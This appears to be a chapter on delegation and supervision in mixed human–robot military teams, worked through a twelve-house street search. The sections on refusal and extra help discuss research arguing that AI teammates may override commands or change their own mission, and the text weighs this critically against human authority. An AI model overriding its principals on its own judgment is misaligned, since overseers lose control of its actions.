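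Standard deontic logic also assumes that obligations never conflict, which is unrealistic for a patrol. Suppose the operator orders UAV 3 to follow a suspect, who then runs into the village. UAV 3 cannot both follow the suspect and stay out of the village's airspace. The logic can show that the order and the prohibition conflict, but not which one to break. KAoS resolves such conflicts by ranking policies and applying the highest-ranked one. If the patrol leader has ranked the prohibition higher, UAV 3 stops at the edge of the village.

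### A complete exchange

The next table tracks the two agreements during the search. UAV 3 has already accepted WA-2. The messages are invented and omit the routing fields.

| ID | Type | From and to | Replies to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Propose | Operator to UGV 2 | – | Report any suspicious person within 10 seconds |
| m2 | Not understood | SAIL server to operator | m1 | No shared concept "suspicious" |
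| m3 | Propose | Operator to UGV 2 | – | WA-1, with "possibly hostile" instead |
| m4 | Accept | UGV 2 to operator | m3 | WA-1 |
| m5 | Inform | UGV 2 to operator | – | Possibly hostile person behind house 9; picture attached |
| m6 | Understood | Operator to UGV 2 | m5 | – |
| m7 | Request | Operator to UAV 3 | – | Follow this person |
| m8 | Reject | UAV 3 to operator | m7 | The route crosses the village; conflicts with WA-2 |
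| m9 | Propose | UAV 3 to operator | m8 | Watch from the edge of the village |
| m10 | Accept | Operator to UAV 3 | m9 | – |
| m11 | Cancel | Operator to UGV 2 | – | End WA-1; the search is over |
| m12 | Understood | UGV 2 to operator | m11 | – |

If m5 arrives within ten seconds of the detection, UGV 2 has satisfied WA-1 for that person. The counterproposal in m9 follows TNO's plans, but SAIL could not yet handle counterproposals at the end of 2021.

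### When a machine may refuse

Van Diggelen and colleagues deliberately allow machines to reject orders. They give the example of a person who orders a drone back to the command post. If its battery is too low, the drone should report the problem instead of trying and failing. If the route may expose it to enemy fire, which conflicts with the team's goal of staying safe, it should propose an alternative. If it still has to photograph an area under an earlier order, and it is unclear which order comes first, it should raise the matter with the person. The researchers acknowledge that it is still difficult to define exactly what such a "soft" order means.

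Armed forces generally require soldiers to obey lawful orders even if they disagree, and to refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. Longin and Nguyen distinguish delegation by request, which the receiver may decline, from delegation by order, which creates an obligation once someone with the necessary authority gives it. HATCL has a message type for requests but none for orders.

Two of TNO's grounds for refusal fit military practice well. A soldier who reports that a vehicle has no fuel is not disobeying, and one who receives conflicting orders can ask which comes first. Refusing because an order conflicts with the team's goal is more controversial, since the machine has to judge what the goal requires. The commander may have accepted the danger for a reason missing from the drone's data. For example, the drone may be there to draw fire away from the soldiers.

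*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that AI teammates should sometimes override an instruction to prevent harm, as a guide dog does when it refuses to step in front of a car. In a five-step model by Mirsky and Stone, the machine first needs standing objectives, such as keeping its handler safe. It then interprets the person's immediate aim, infers how the person plans to achieve it, and checks that plan against both the aim and the standing objectives. If the plan conflicts with either, the machine asks for clarification, suggests another plan or, if necessary, overrides the command. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game in which a leader suggests actions and a follower obeys, or disobeys to prevent harm.

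Disobedience is easy to justify in a guide dog because the dog can see a car that its handler cannot, and stopping is usually safe. In the street search, stopping could endanger any soldiers using UGV 2 as cover.

A military version of HATCL could add an Order type. The machine could reply that it is unable to comply, that the order conflicts with another, or that it has information suggesting the order would harm the team. If the commander then repeated the order, the machine would carry it out unless doing so broke a policy that the commander had no authority to lift. This would preserve the duty to obey while giving the commander the machine's information and creating a record that the machine had warned the commander.

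Machines can also be too willing to accept orders. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that AI agents may hesitate to challenge or reject a request because they tend to please users and follow instructions. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations to describe instructions that a subordinate carries out without considering them critically. They want agents to think critically about a request and ask for confirmation when the context makes it ambiguous.

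If a language model in UGV 2 accepted every order, its acceptance would not show whether the robot could climb the stairs of house 7. The model's reply should therefore depend on a separate check of the robot's battery, equipment and available time.

### Helping more than the order requires

A robot can accept an order and then do something else because its software calculates that the alternative would help more. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. Suppose the operator orders UGV 2 to enter house 7 by the front door and map the house.

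- **Literal help:** UGV 2 does exactly that.
- **Overhelp:** It also maps the shed behind the house.
- **Critical help:** It maps the house but goes in by the back door.
- **Critical overhelp:** It goes in by the back door and maps the shed as well.
- **Hyper-critical help:** It abandons the map to stay with an injured resident, because it infers that the patrol leader would want this, although nobody mentioned it.

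People often expect and welcome such initiative. But Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that it can disrupt a plan involving others, for instance if soldiers are entering the yard when the robot arrives at the shed. The robot and the patrol leader may also disagree about the result. UGV 2 might treat its map as complete even though the leader knows there is a cellar. Even if the result is good, the robot may have had no authority to change the order.

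An experiment in a Rome museum suggests that people may like the result of a robot's extra help but be less satisfied with the robot. In *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), 84 visitors asked a small humanoid robot for a virtual tour of art from a period they chose. When giving literal help, the robot picked the most relevant works from that period. When giving critical help, it also considered important works from other periods and how crowded the simulated rooms were. Visitors preferred the tour when the robot gave critical help, but they were less satisfied with the robot. The researchers had expected them to be more satisfied with both the tour and the robot's behaviour.

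Nobody's safety depended on that tour, so the experiment cannot show how soldiers would react. Soldiers might be grateful if a robot found a safer door, or angry because they had been covering the other one. The experiment does show that designers should measure satisfaction with the result and with the machine separately.

The patrol leader can state beforehand how much initiative each task allows. UGV 2 might be free to change its route between houses but have to follow orders about doors and people literally. Hyper-critical help, in which a robot acts on interests nobody stated, needs the tightest limits because the robot has in effect changed its own mission. In Mirsky's appealing example, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to remove explosives from a fire, but on patrol a wrong inference could take a robot into somebody's home. The robot should propose the change and wait for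 an answer. A separate rule, made beforehand, should cover finding an injured person while the radio is down.

### Mismatches that an agreement catches and misses

An explicit agreement reveals a mismatch only if the mismatch leads to a rejection, a failed translation or a missed deadline. The following cases are also invented.

| What goes wrong | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| The operator uses a term that the team does not share | Not understood |
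| UGV 2 has too little battery power for house 12 | Reject, if the robot checks before replying |
| UGV 2 detects a possibly hostile person but reports after 20 seconds | A violation of WA-1 |
| The robot's software defines "possibly hostile" as visibly armed, so UGV 2 ignores an unarmed lookout | Accept, and no violation |
| UGV 2 mistakes a rifle for a broom | Accept, and no violation |
| UGV 2 maps the shed without being asked | No violation, unless a rule forbids it |
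| Somebody without authority permits entry to house 7 | An accepted request |

The last case was a practical problem for SAIL. In 2021, Haije and colleagues still described a permission management system as a future extension. Until the software checks the sender's authority, an accepted order shows only that the robot agreed to it.

The example of the lookout and the rifle shows why the wording of the condition matters. WA-1 applies when UGV 2 *detects* a possibly hostile person. If UGV 2 misses someone, it is not required to report, and the record looks the same as if nobody had been there. The operator could change the condition to "when a hostile person is present", which would make the missed report a violation. But the robot still could not report somebody it had failed to recognise, so people would discover the violation only from another source.

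Tomašev and colleagues recommend delegating a task only if somebody can verify the outcome, and splitting it further if nobody can. They also want both sides to agree on monitoring before work begins. For WA-1, the operator could subscribe to reports of every person UGV 2 detects, including those it classifies as harmless, and check some of the pictures. This might reveal the rifle or the lookout, but it would take time the operator may not have, and it would miss anybody the robot failed to detect.

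Agreements can also bind the people in the team. Tomašev and colleagues argue that contracts should protect the party doing the work as well as the one delegating it. In the street search, UGV 1 leaves a house if nobody answers its request within 60 seconds. The operator could therefore agree to answer within that time. If the robot left several houses unsearched, the patrol leader could check the record to see whether the operator had missed the deadline and, if so, give the operator fewer robots to supervise.

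## Checking that the mission can be done and passing parts of it on

A robot that accepts an order it cannot finish causes more trouble than one that refuses, because the patrol leader will rely on it. Before UGV 1 accepts the street search, software should check whether the robot has enough time, battery power and equipment, and whether another vehicle has to take over part of the work. The Linköping delegation framework combines these two steps. It was designed with emergency services in mind, and in its main scenario uncrewed helicopters look for survivors after a tsunami and bring them food, water and medicine.

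### What must hold before and after

A speech act is an utterance that itself changes something, as a promise creates an obligation. Doherty and colleagues define delegation as a speech act, S-Delegate(A, B, τ), in which a delegator A gives a task τ to a contractor B. To Falcone and Castelfranchi's pair of an action and its result they add a third part:

τ = ⟨α, φ, constraints⟩

α is a plan (possibly empty), φ is the goal, and the constraints limit things like time, place and resources. B can refuse. Four conditions must hold before the delegation can succeed, and six results follow when it does. In the table, A is the operator and B is UGV 1.

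| | Condition | In the street search |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Goal_A(φ) | The operator wants maps of all twelve houses |
| Before | Bel_A Can_B(τ) | The operator believes that UGV 1 can do the task |
| Before | Bel_A Dependent(A, B, τ) | The operator believes that they depend on UGV 1 for it |
| Before | Bel_B Can_B(τ) | UGV 1 "believes" that it can do the task |
| After | Goal_B(φ) and Bel_B Goal_B(φ) | UGV 1 has the goal, and a record of having it |
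| After | Committed_B(τ) | UGV 1 has committed itself to the task |
| After | Bel_B Goal_A(φ) | UGV 1 has a record that the operator wants the maps |
| After | Can_B(τ) | UGV 1 can do the task |
| After | Intend_A(do_B(α, constraints)) | The operator intends UGV 1 to carry out the plan within its limits |
| After | MutualBel_AB(all of the above, and SociallyCommitted(B, A, τ)) | Both sides share all this, and UGV 1 owes the task to the operator |

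The software has simple counterparts to these beliefs. UGV 1 counts as believing that it can do the task if a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, finds a solution. The robot then sends a proposal, which gives the operator reason to believe this too. The software assumes that people only delegate tasks they want done. It can establish dependence by offering the task to the delegator's own platform first and looking elsewhere only if that fails.

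One of the results is stronger than this procedure can support. Before the exchange, UGV 1 only believes that it can do the task. Afterwards, according to the formula, it can do the task, although the two sides have only exchanged messages. Doherty, Heintz and Landén concede in *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics* that the ability can only be a belief, since something unforeseen may still prevent the task from being done. An operator should likewise take an accepted order to mean only that the vehicle believes it can do the task.

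### A tree that software can calculate with

The framework describes a mission as a task specification tree. The branches end in elementary actions, such as flying to a point or scanning an area, or in goals for which a planner still has to find actions. The nodes above them control the order. A sequence node runs its branches one after another, and a concurrent node runs them during the same period. A loop node repeats a branch, and a select node picks one branch once the facts are known.

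Every node in the Linköping tree has slots for its start time, its end time and the platform that will carry it out. It may have others, such as speed or area. Constraints limit these values and link them between nodes. TNO's play ontology splits a mission in a similar way, but the times and platforms in the Linköping tree let a solver test the whole plan before the mission starts.

The tree specifies what should happen, and each vehicle has its own program for carrying out each type of node. The same "fly to" node can therefore run on the group's converted Yamaha helicopter, which weighs up to 95 kg, or on its LinkQuad drone, which weighs at most 1.4 kg.

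The street search could have the following tree. Times are in minutes, and s and e mark the start and end of each node.

- **N0, concurrent:** search the street (UGV 1 coordinates). s₀ = 0 and e₀ ≤ 60
  - **N1, sequence:** search houses 1 to 6 (UGV 1). s₀ ≤ s₁, e₁ ≤ e₀ and e₁ − s₁ ≤ 90
    - One node for each house, with e − s = 9
  - **N2, sequence:** search houses 7 to 12 (UGV 2). s₀ ≤ s₂, e₂ ≤ e₀ and e₂ − s₂ ≤ 90
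    - One node for each house, with e − s = 9
  - **N3, elementary action:** watch the street (UAV 3). s₃ = s₀, e₃ = e₀ and e₃ − s₃ ≤ the drone's flight time

The limits of 60 and 90 come from the deadline and the batteries, and the 9 includes a minute of travel. A node for a house would contain a select node, because nobody knows beforehand whether the robot will find people there. In one branch, the robot enters and maps the house. In the other, it leaves the house and marks it as unsearched. Later versions of the framework also have nodes that require a person's approval, so the tree can include the patrol leader's permission to enter.

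### Can two robots search twelve houses in an hour?

Suppose UGV 2 is unavailable and UGV 1 has to take both N1 and N2. It cannot be in two houses at once, so the times add up:

12 × (8 + 1) = 108 minutes

This breaks the 60-minute deadline. Extending the deadline would not help, because the battery lasts only 90 minutes and would be flat after ten houses. With both robots, each has half the work:

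6 × (8 + 1) = 54 minutes

Now 54 is less than 60 and less than 90, so the plan passes for the ground robots with six minutes to spare.

The robot uses up those six minutes if it has to ask permission at all six of its houses and the operator takes the full minute allowed for each answer. It then finishes after exactly 60 minutes, with no time left for a delay such as a heavy door. The plan fails if the houses take on average more than a minute longer than expected. A solver given the estimate of eight minutes will report that the plan is feasible, but not how small the margin is. The patrol leader should ask for the margin as well, or have the solver repeat the check with pessimistic times.

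The drone may be the real problem. A LinkQuad can fly for up to 40 minutes, so a drone like it could not watch the street for 54. The solver would reject N3, and somebody would have to add a battery change, a second drone, or a gap in the surveillance. People make this kind of mistake when they think mainly about the ground robots.

Behind the arithmetic is a formal version of "can". For an elementary action, a platform can do the task if it has the right capabilities, which are fixed, and enough resources, which change over time, and if all the constraints are consistent. A typical constraint for movement is

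e = s + distance / speed, with speed_min ≤ speed ≤ speed_max

If the doors are 30 metres apart and UGV 1 drives at 0.5 metres per second, it takes one minute to travel between them. For a sequence or concurrent node, the platform must be able to do each branch itself or find another platform that will accept it, and the constraints on the entire tree must still be consistent. Checking a tree therefore includes deciding which platform will do each branch.

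### Bids, proposals and second thoughts

Delegation in the Linköping framework goes through these steps:

1. The operator's station asks which platforms have the basic capabilities for the top node.
2. Those platforms bid. A bid is the extra cost of the node on top of the work the platform already has, measured for example in minutes.
3. The station sends the lowest bidder a call for proposals. That platform adds its own limits to the constraints and asks the solver whether a solution remains. If there is none, it refuses and the next bidder gets the call.
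4. The platform repeats the procedure for each branch below the node, and may give a branch to itself or to another platform.
5. If nobody can take a branch, the search goes back and changes an earlier choice.
6. Once every node has a platform, the operator receives a complete proposal. Until the operator responds, the platforms hold the necessary time and resources in reserve.
7. The operator accepts the proposal, rejects it or asks for another. The vehicles start only after an acceptance.

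Without the reservations, UGV 2 could offer to search six houses and then accept another job while the operator was still reading the proposal.

A platform takes longer to accept a goal, such as "have a map of house 7", because it has to call its planner, find a plan and place every action in that plan before it can make a proposal. Doherty and colleagues also describe a closer combination of planning and delegation, in which the planner adds one action at a time and immediately tries to delegate it. If no vehicle can perform an action, the planner stops before building the rest of a useless plan.

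The designers' example of delivering supplies shows why the search must be able to revise its earlier choices. Five survivors need a box each. Four are close together, so an aircraft can take their boxes most of the way on one carrier. The fifth is far off. In the first proposal, aircraft 1 and 2 load two boxes each onto the carrier. Aircraft 1, the only one that can lift the carrier, flies it out and hands over all four boxes, while aircraft 2 takes the fifth box to the distant survivor. The mission takes 58 minutes.

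The operator, who expected a much faster mission, adds a 30-minute limit. The solver finds the old allocation impossible, so the search undoes its choices, starting from the end of the tree, until a solution seems possible again. It tries having aircraft 1 load three of the boxes, but aircraft 2 still reaches the distant survivor too late. In the final plan, aircraft 1 loads all four boxes, flies the carrier and delivers one box. A third aircraft, borrowed from another operator, delivers the other three, and aircraft 2 goes straight to the distant survivor.

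The lowest bids had produced a plan that took almost twice as long as necessary. Aircraft 1 was closest to the survivors after flying the carrier, so it made the best bid for every delivery there and had to make the deliveries one after another. The method is designed to find a plan that satisfies the constraints, not the fastest one. A commander who sets no deadline may get a slow mission without learning that a quicker one was available.

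In *Complex Task Allocation for Delegation*, Landén (2011) tested the algorithm on trees from the rescue scenarios. It could allocate trees of up to 130 nodes, enough for typical missions of this kind. Without a deadline, the number of platforms made little difference to the number of messages. But when the deadline was too short for even the fastest possible plan, the algorithm could spend a great deal of effort on attempts that could not succeed.

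The street search shows why. If the patrol leader does not fix who takes which house, there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to divide twelve houses between two robots. Only the 924 that give each robot six houses meet the 60-minute limit, and none would meet a 50-minute limit. In that case, a search that relies on trying alternatives must go through many of them before it can report failure. A quick calculation beforehand would show that no division can work, because 108 minutes of work shared by two robots takes at least 54 minutes. Designers should put such tests before the full search, especially when a patrol is waiting for the answer.

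### What flew and what ran on a computer

In *Delegation-Based Collaboration*, Doherty and Heintz report that they tested the complete system in simulation and only some parts of it in real flights. The 58-minute and 30-minute plans are therefore evidence that the algorithm can reorganise a mission, but they don't record real deliveries of boxes by helicopter.

Field work continued with a case study in *Hastily formed knowledge networks and distributed situation awareness for collaborative robotics* (Doherty, Berger and colleagues, 2021), in which several drones carried out a 3D mapping mission in a rescue scenario. The study mainly concerned how robots and people share what they know, and the group built a separate system for this that works with the delegation framework. The framework is now a central part of WARA-PS, a Swedish research arena for public safety, where researchers have tried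 it in the field with different kinds of vehicle.

The arena belongs to WASP, a Swedish research programme that lists Saab Kockums, Combitech, Ericsson and Sectra Communications in the arena's core team, alongside Linköping University and KTH in Stockholm. Saab Kockums builds submarines and naval ships, so the defence industry has direct access to this work. However, no enemy jams the radio in a rescue exercise, and the Linköping method needs a lot of messages. A patrol should therefore complete the bidding before the robots enter the first cellar.

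### When a machine delegates to a machine

In the tree above, UGV 1 coordinates the search and UGV 2 searches half the houses, so UGV 1 is both the operator's contractor and UGV 2's delegator. Doherty and colleagues always assign the overall job to a single agent, which may delegate parts of it but must run the top node itself. If UGV 1 could pass the entire search to UGV 2, it would only be a middleman, and the operator could have delegated to UGV 2 directly.

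The terms of UGV 1's task also apply to any contractor that takes on part of it. Constraints accumulate down the tree, so UGV 1 can give UGV 2 an earlier deadline but not a later one, and it cannot drop the prohibition on entering occupied houses. A delegator can also forbid the contractor to pass on any of the work.

Permissions need more care than prohibitions when a robot passes on part of its task. Suppose the patrol leader has allowed UGV 1 to enter house 4 although someone is at home, and UGV 1 then passes that job to UGV 2. The leader may have agreed because UGV 1 has a loudspeaker and the resident has already seen it, reasons that might not apply to UGV 2. A permission should name both the robot and the house, and it should lapse if another robot takes over the job.

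After the operator has approved a plan, the contractors keep some freedom. A robot that is running late may drive faster within the delegator's limits. Doubling UGV 1's speed between doors would save half a minute per house, or three minutes over six houses. A robot must get confirmation from its delegator before going beyond the limits it was given.

That last rule is not enough when the delegator is a machine. UGV 2 would send its request to UGV 1, whose software could approve the change without the operator knowing. The patrol leader should list the changes that only a person may confirm, such as entering a house by another door or skipping a house, and each robot's software should send those requests to a person, however long the chain of delegation is.

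Recent schemes for software agents divide roles in much the same way. *AutoSwarm* (2026) gives each delegated task a responsible agent, which carries it out and revises it, and a supervising agent, which remains accountable for the larger objective and reviews the result by default. One agent can supervise some tasks while executing others. Such a scheme can help an investigator trace the order back to the patrol leader by showing which agent passed on which task, but it cannot make a program answerable.

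### Two commanders, one vehicle

In the supply example, the third aircraft belongs to a second operator, who is running another mission nearby and has no work for it at that moment. The framework lets the first operator borrow it but adds a penalty to its bids to reflect the second operator's claim. The aircraft therefore loses most auctions to the first operator's own machines and is used only when they cannot meet the deadline.

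A cost for borrowing another team's robot works among rescue services that want to help one another, but it is a poor substitute for permission between two patrols. If the cost were high enough, the second patrol's robot would rarely leave, but it might do so just when its own soldiers needed it. An armed force would do better to have the owner grant the loan, with conditions, before bidding starts.

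The solver can then include those conditions. Suppose UGV 2 belongs to a neighbouring patrol that wants it free after 50 minutes. It can search five houses in that time, taking 45 minutes. UGV 1 would need 63 minutes to search the other seven, so the solver rejects the plan. The two patrol leaders then have to decide by radio whether to keep UGV 2 four minutes longer or leave one house for later.

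Each vehicle also keeps a record of its bookings. In Landén's example, an aircraft is booked to scan an area for 200 seconds, and the solver cannot schedule its next flight to start before the scan ends. Bookings can move if the original delegator's limits allow it. UGV 2 needs 54 of its 60 minutes for its six houses, so its software could first accept a job of up to six minutes for the neighbouring patrol and still meet the deadline. A six-minute job would use up the first patrol leader's entire reserve without the leader's agreement. A leader who wants to keep the reserve has to state it as a constraint, for instance by requiring UGV 2 to start at once.

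### Who should choose?

With two robots and twelve houses, the operator can divide the work in a few seconds and leave only the checking to software. The operator may also know things that nobody has entered into the software, for example that UGV 2 has been pulling to the left since this morning. But the operator can't keep dividing the work by hand as the number of vehicles grows, or when under fire.

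A central planner, such as the one SAIL's developers proposed, could make the choice instead. It can compare all the vehicles at once, but it needs an accurate and current description of each. Doherty and colleagues decided against keeping that knowledge in one place because vehicles differ so much, come and go during a mission, and are hard to keep track of. In an auction, each vehicle calculates its bid from its own battery, position and schedule, so the other vehicles do not need those details. The allocation was also still complex to calculate when Landén wrote it as a single central problem.

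An auction alone works well only when tasks are independent. Here they are not, because what a robot should bid for house 8 depends on whether it is already going to house 7. Auctioning the tasks one at a time can lead to a dead end, as nearly happened in the carrier example. Letting robots bid on bundles of tasks accounts for these connections, but twelve houses can form 4,095 bundles, and choosing the best combination of bids is itself a very hard problem. In the Linköping method, the bids only determine which platform the algorithm tries first. The solver checks whether that choice is acceptable, and the search can undo it if it leads to a dead end. This is the right division of work for missions in which any workable plan is hard to find.

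More recently, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained an AI manager to choose whether a human or an automated driver should control a car. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through rewards and penalties. The manager observes only the situation and what happens after each choice, so it doesn't need access to either driver's decision process. The chosen driver keeps control until the car breaks a constraint, such as keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. The manager then chooses again and may pick the same driver.

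In simulated driving, the team in some cases performed at about 187% of the better driver's level alone. The gain was possible because the drivers had different weaknesses. When one driver was clearly better, the manager learned to prefer that one.

A learned manager could discover that UGV 2 does badly in dark houses despite having the same specifications as UGV 1, which neither an auction nor a central planner would detect. But this manager puts one party in control at a time, and the street search needs two robots working at once. It also steps in only after somebody has broken a constraint. That may be acceptable for a following distance in a simulator, but not for entering an occupied home, where the harm is done once the robot is inside. On patrol, a learned manager could at most suggest who should be assigned a house, and whether the robot may go would still depend on the solver and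 the prohibitions.

### Orders in plain language

Doherty and colleagues expected a mission to come from a text editor, a graphical interface for one type of mission, or an automated planner. All three produce a task specification tree, and every tree goes through the same check. A patrol leader will not type the tree by hand. In their rescue scenario, the operator only approves where supplies should go, and the planner writes the rest.

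A fourth way to produce the tree is to have a language model draft it from the patrol leader's order, such as "Search all twelve houses within the hour, and stay out if anyone's home." The model does not have to be completely reliable, because later steps would catch several of its mistakes. If the draft has UGV 2 open a door with an arm it does not have, no platform will offer to take that node. If the draft gives all twelve houses to UGV 1, the solver rejects the plan because it would take 108 minutes.

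The solver would miss other mistakes. If the model changes 60 minutes to 90, a plan in which UGV 1 searches ten houses and UGV 2 searches two exactly meets both the deadline and the battery limit, so the solver accepts it. If the model leaves out the prohibition on occupied houses, the solver can't test for it and accepts that plan too. The solver can show that the tree is feasible, but it can't check whether the tree matches what the patrol leader meant.

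A military design therefore needs two safeguards besides the solver. Ordinary software, outside the language model, should add the standing prohibitions to every tree so that the model cannot omit them. The operator should also get a short, plain summary of the deadline, the division of houses and the prohibitions, generated from the finished tree. If the language model wrote this summary from the conversation instead, the summary could give the deadline as 60 minutes when the tree contained 90.

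In *AutoSwarm*, the delegating agent sets criteria for a result's content, supporting evidence and stated assumptions, and the supervising agent reviews the result. This works well for a written report because the agent can revise a bad draft, but a robot cannot undo entering the wrong house. When a language model's plan will move a vehicle, the decisive check therefore has to come before the vehicle starts. It should consist of calculations and fixed rules, because a second language model reviewing the plan may make the same mistake as the first.

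## Supervising delegated tasks and tracing decisions

A plan can pass every check and still go wrong once the robots are moving. Somebody has to review what they have done, notice problems in time and decide how to respond. If the search ends badly, an investigator will also want to know who made each decision.

### Who checks the result

Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" narrowly, to mean an action that checks whether another action succeeded or whether some state of the world still holds. Checking is therefore a separate task, and they describe four ways to assign it. The following table shows what each way means for oversight, using UGV 1's map of house 3 as an example.

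| Who checks | Example | Consequence for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The delegator | The patrol leader opens the map | The leader sees the evidence but has less time for everything else |
| The delegate | UGV 1 compares the map with the outline of the house | People lose no time, but a fault that spoiled the search can spoil the check too |
| A third party | The operator opens the map | The check is independent, but the leader has to trust the operator's judgement |
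| Nobody | The leader counts the house as done | A mistake comes to light only if it causes trouble |

The robot's own check requires no human effort, but it can repeat the original error. If UGV 1 cannot recognise a cellar door, it will leave the cellar off the map, and its check will not detect the omission. Using UGV 2 as the third party would help little if both robots run the same recognition software.

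Falcone and Castelfranchi note that people may settle who checks the work implicitly, through their roles or their earlier dealings with each other. In a mixed team, this can leave work unchecked without anyone having decided to skip the check. For example, the patrol leader may assume that the operator looks at every map, while the operator treats the robot's "complete" as final. The leader should name a checker for every result that matters. A map needs only one check, but for a task with no end product, the leader should also set how often to check. UAV 3 needs repeated checks, for instance, because it could stop watching the street at any moment.

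### Deciding when to interrupt

One person cannot check several machines all the time. Management by exception removes the need for constant checking, but much then depends on which events the software treats as exceptions. TNO's prototype for guarding a base, which uses drones simulated in Gazebo, is subject to this problem.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a proactive communication function in SAIL that chooses what to report to a person. It determines whether information is relevant based on the current task, the person's state and the system's capabilities. It should report only what the person needs, to avoid overloading them. This requires some knowledge of what people intend. For example, an open back door matters far more to a patrol leader who is about to send soldiers through the yard than to one who isn't.

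A simple rule with invented numbers shows how software could decide when to interrupt an operator. The software rates each event's relevance and the operator's load from 0 to 1, and interrupts if the relevance is higher. Suppose the operator is flying UAV 3 by hand, which puts their load at 0.7. A routine battery report scores 0.1 and goes into a list for later. A message that UGV 1 is stuck at a heavy door scores 0.5 and waits until the operator is less busy. A message that UGV 2 has broken down scores 0.9 and appears on the screen at once. But if shooting starts and the load rises to 0.95, the rule holds back the breakdown message too. Requests for decisions that only people may make should therefore bypass the score, and go to the patrol leader if the operator is too busy to answer.

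An operator's mental workload is hard to estimate. In 2021 Haije and colleagues described an add-on that would calculate it from, for example, a camera picture or the number of open tasks, and share the result with the rest of the team's software. SAIL could support such add-ons in theory, but TNO had not yet tested this. The number of open tasks is also a crude measure, because an operator with only one may be carrying a casualty.

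A more serious problem is that management by exception leaves people badly prepared for the exceptions, like the base commander who knows little about the situation when an urgent call comes. *Human factors* researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop". *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* describes the same risk on warships, where information can overwhelm people in intense periods, while in slack periods they may not build the awareness they need to intervene later. It proposes automation that adapts to the operator's needs, within limits agreed with the operator beforehand.

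Better explanations can help. SAIL's design includes a function that explains why the machine chose a course of action and selects the explanations useful to the person using it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly suggests presenting the basis for an AI system's recommendation in an easily understood form, but warns that the recommendation may still bias the person's decision. Explanations also take time to read. The operator in the street search would be better prepared if they had been opening every third map, because they would already know the street and how well each robot was doing.

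### Starting with a summary

DASH, TNO's concept for delegation, combines plays with a web of interaction modules and graphs of who depends on whom. To limit how much a supervisor has to read, it also includes what Haije and colleagues call drill-down, in which the supervisor first receives abstract information and asks for detail only when they need it.

SAIL's messages suit this approach because they follow the structure of the task. An operator can ask a robot for its goal, then its play, plan, current task and current action. Other messages cover its battery, position and connection strength. A robot can also send a heat map of suspected activity or of where it has recently been.

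The weakness of providing detail only on request is that people ask for it only where the summary gives them a reason to. If the screen shows "6 of 12 houses searched", the operator has no reason to open the map of house 9, even if UGV 2 skipped a dark room there. A summary should therefore include doubts as well as progress, for example "6 of 12 searched, 2 with unclear rooms, 3 not checked by a person".

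### A robot fails at minute 27

After 27 minutes, UGV 1 has searched houses 1 to 3 and UGV 2 has searched houses 7 to 9. UGV 2 then breaks down. Six houses remain, and UGV 1 has 33 minutes before the deadline. At nine minutes per house,

33 / 9 ≈ 3.7

so it can finish three more houses in time.

UGV 1 coordinates the search and delegated half of it to UGV 2, so UGV 1's software is the first to handle the failure. It can try to take over UGV 2's houses, but the solver will reject this because six houses take 54 minutes, so the software then has to call the operator. A good first message would briefly state that UGV 2 has stopped at house 9, three houses will miss the deadline, UGV 1 is continuing to house 4, and the patrol leader has to choose what to leave.

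The operator can then ask exactly where UGV 2 is and whether it is blocking a door. They also need its last battery and connection readings, because a robot that has only lost its radio link may already be on its way into house 10. UAV 3 can send a picture to settle this. UGV 2 had also agreed to report possibly hostile people, and nobody has taken over that duty.

The operator should also find out who checked the maps of houses 7 to 9. If only UGV 2 did, the fault that stopped it may also have affected the maps, and the patrol could have up to nine houses left instead of six.

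If the houses stand in one row, with a minute's drive between neighbouring doors, the patrol leader has these options:

| Option | UGV 1 searches | UGV 1 finishes | Houses it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its own list | 4, 5, 6 | Minute 54 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Drive straight to the far end | 10, 11, 12 | Minute 60 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Extend the deadline | 4, 5, 6, then 10, 11, 12 | Minute 84 | None |
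| Send soldiers to the far end | 4, 5, 6 | Minute 54 | 10, 11, 12, for the soldiers |

The software may re-delegate work within the limits people have set. It can let UGV 1 continue with house 4, which was already on its list, and send UAV 3 to look at UGV 2. It must refer all four options in the table to the patrol leader, because each one risks leaving houses unchecked, changes the deadline or endangers soldiers. Any permission UGV 2 had to enter an occupied house lapses, so UGV 1 would need new permission.

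Some of these options leave little or no room for delay. Driving to the far end takes all the remaining time, so if the leader takes even one minute to decide, UGV 1 will miss the deadline at house 12. Extending the deadline leaves six minutes of battery power. If UGV 1 also had to wait a minute for permission at each of its six houses, it would finish with no power for the drive back.

The leader therefore has to choose with little time and perhaps little idea of what has been going on, the conditions that make management by exception dangerous. It would be better to decide before the search what happens if a robot fails. For example, the leader could rule that the other robot finishes its own houses and soldiers take the rest, unless there are signs of injured people elsewhere. The leader could still change the plan at minute 27, but the search would no longer depend on an instant decision.

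### What a record of responsibility needs

Suppose the leader keeps UGV 1 on its own list and sends nobody to the far end. The next morning, somebody finds an injured resident in house 11. An investigator will ask who decided to skip that house, what they knew and whether they had the authority to do so.

To answer, the investigator first needs the messages. Haije and colleagues point out that SAIL's server is well suited to storing them, because every message passes through it before translation. The server could do this without adding anything to the robots, and could trace each message to the team member who sent it. In their example, an operator wants to know why a robot started a play for monitoring somebody. The operator could follow the stored messages back through several team members to the detection that led to the play.

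SAIL had no such record in 2021, though its developers planned to add traceability. They also proposed a memory for the server, but as a buffer that would hold information for a limited time so that many programs could use it without all querying the same robot. A buffer that kept information for only ten minutes, for example, would help during the search but would no longer hold what an investigator needed later.

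A central record also has gaps. Haije and colleagues acknowledge that a single server makes the system brittle and that switching to a backup might leave the data incomplete. When a robot loses contact in a cellar, the server receives nothing while the robot acts alone. Each robot should therefore keep its own log, with an accurate clock, and people should combine the logs after the mission.

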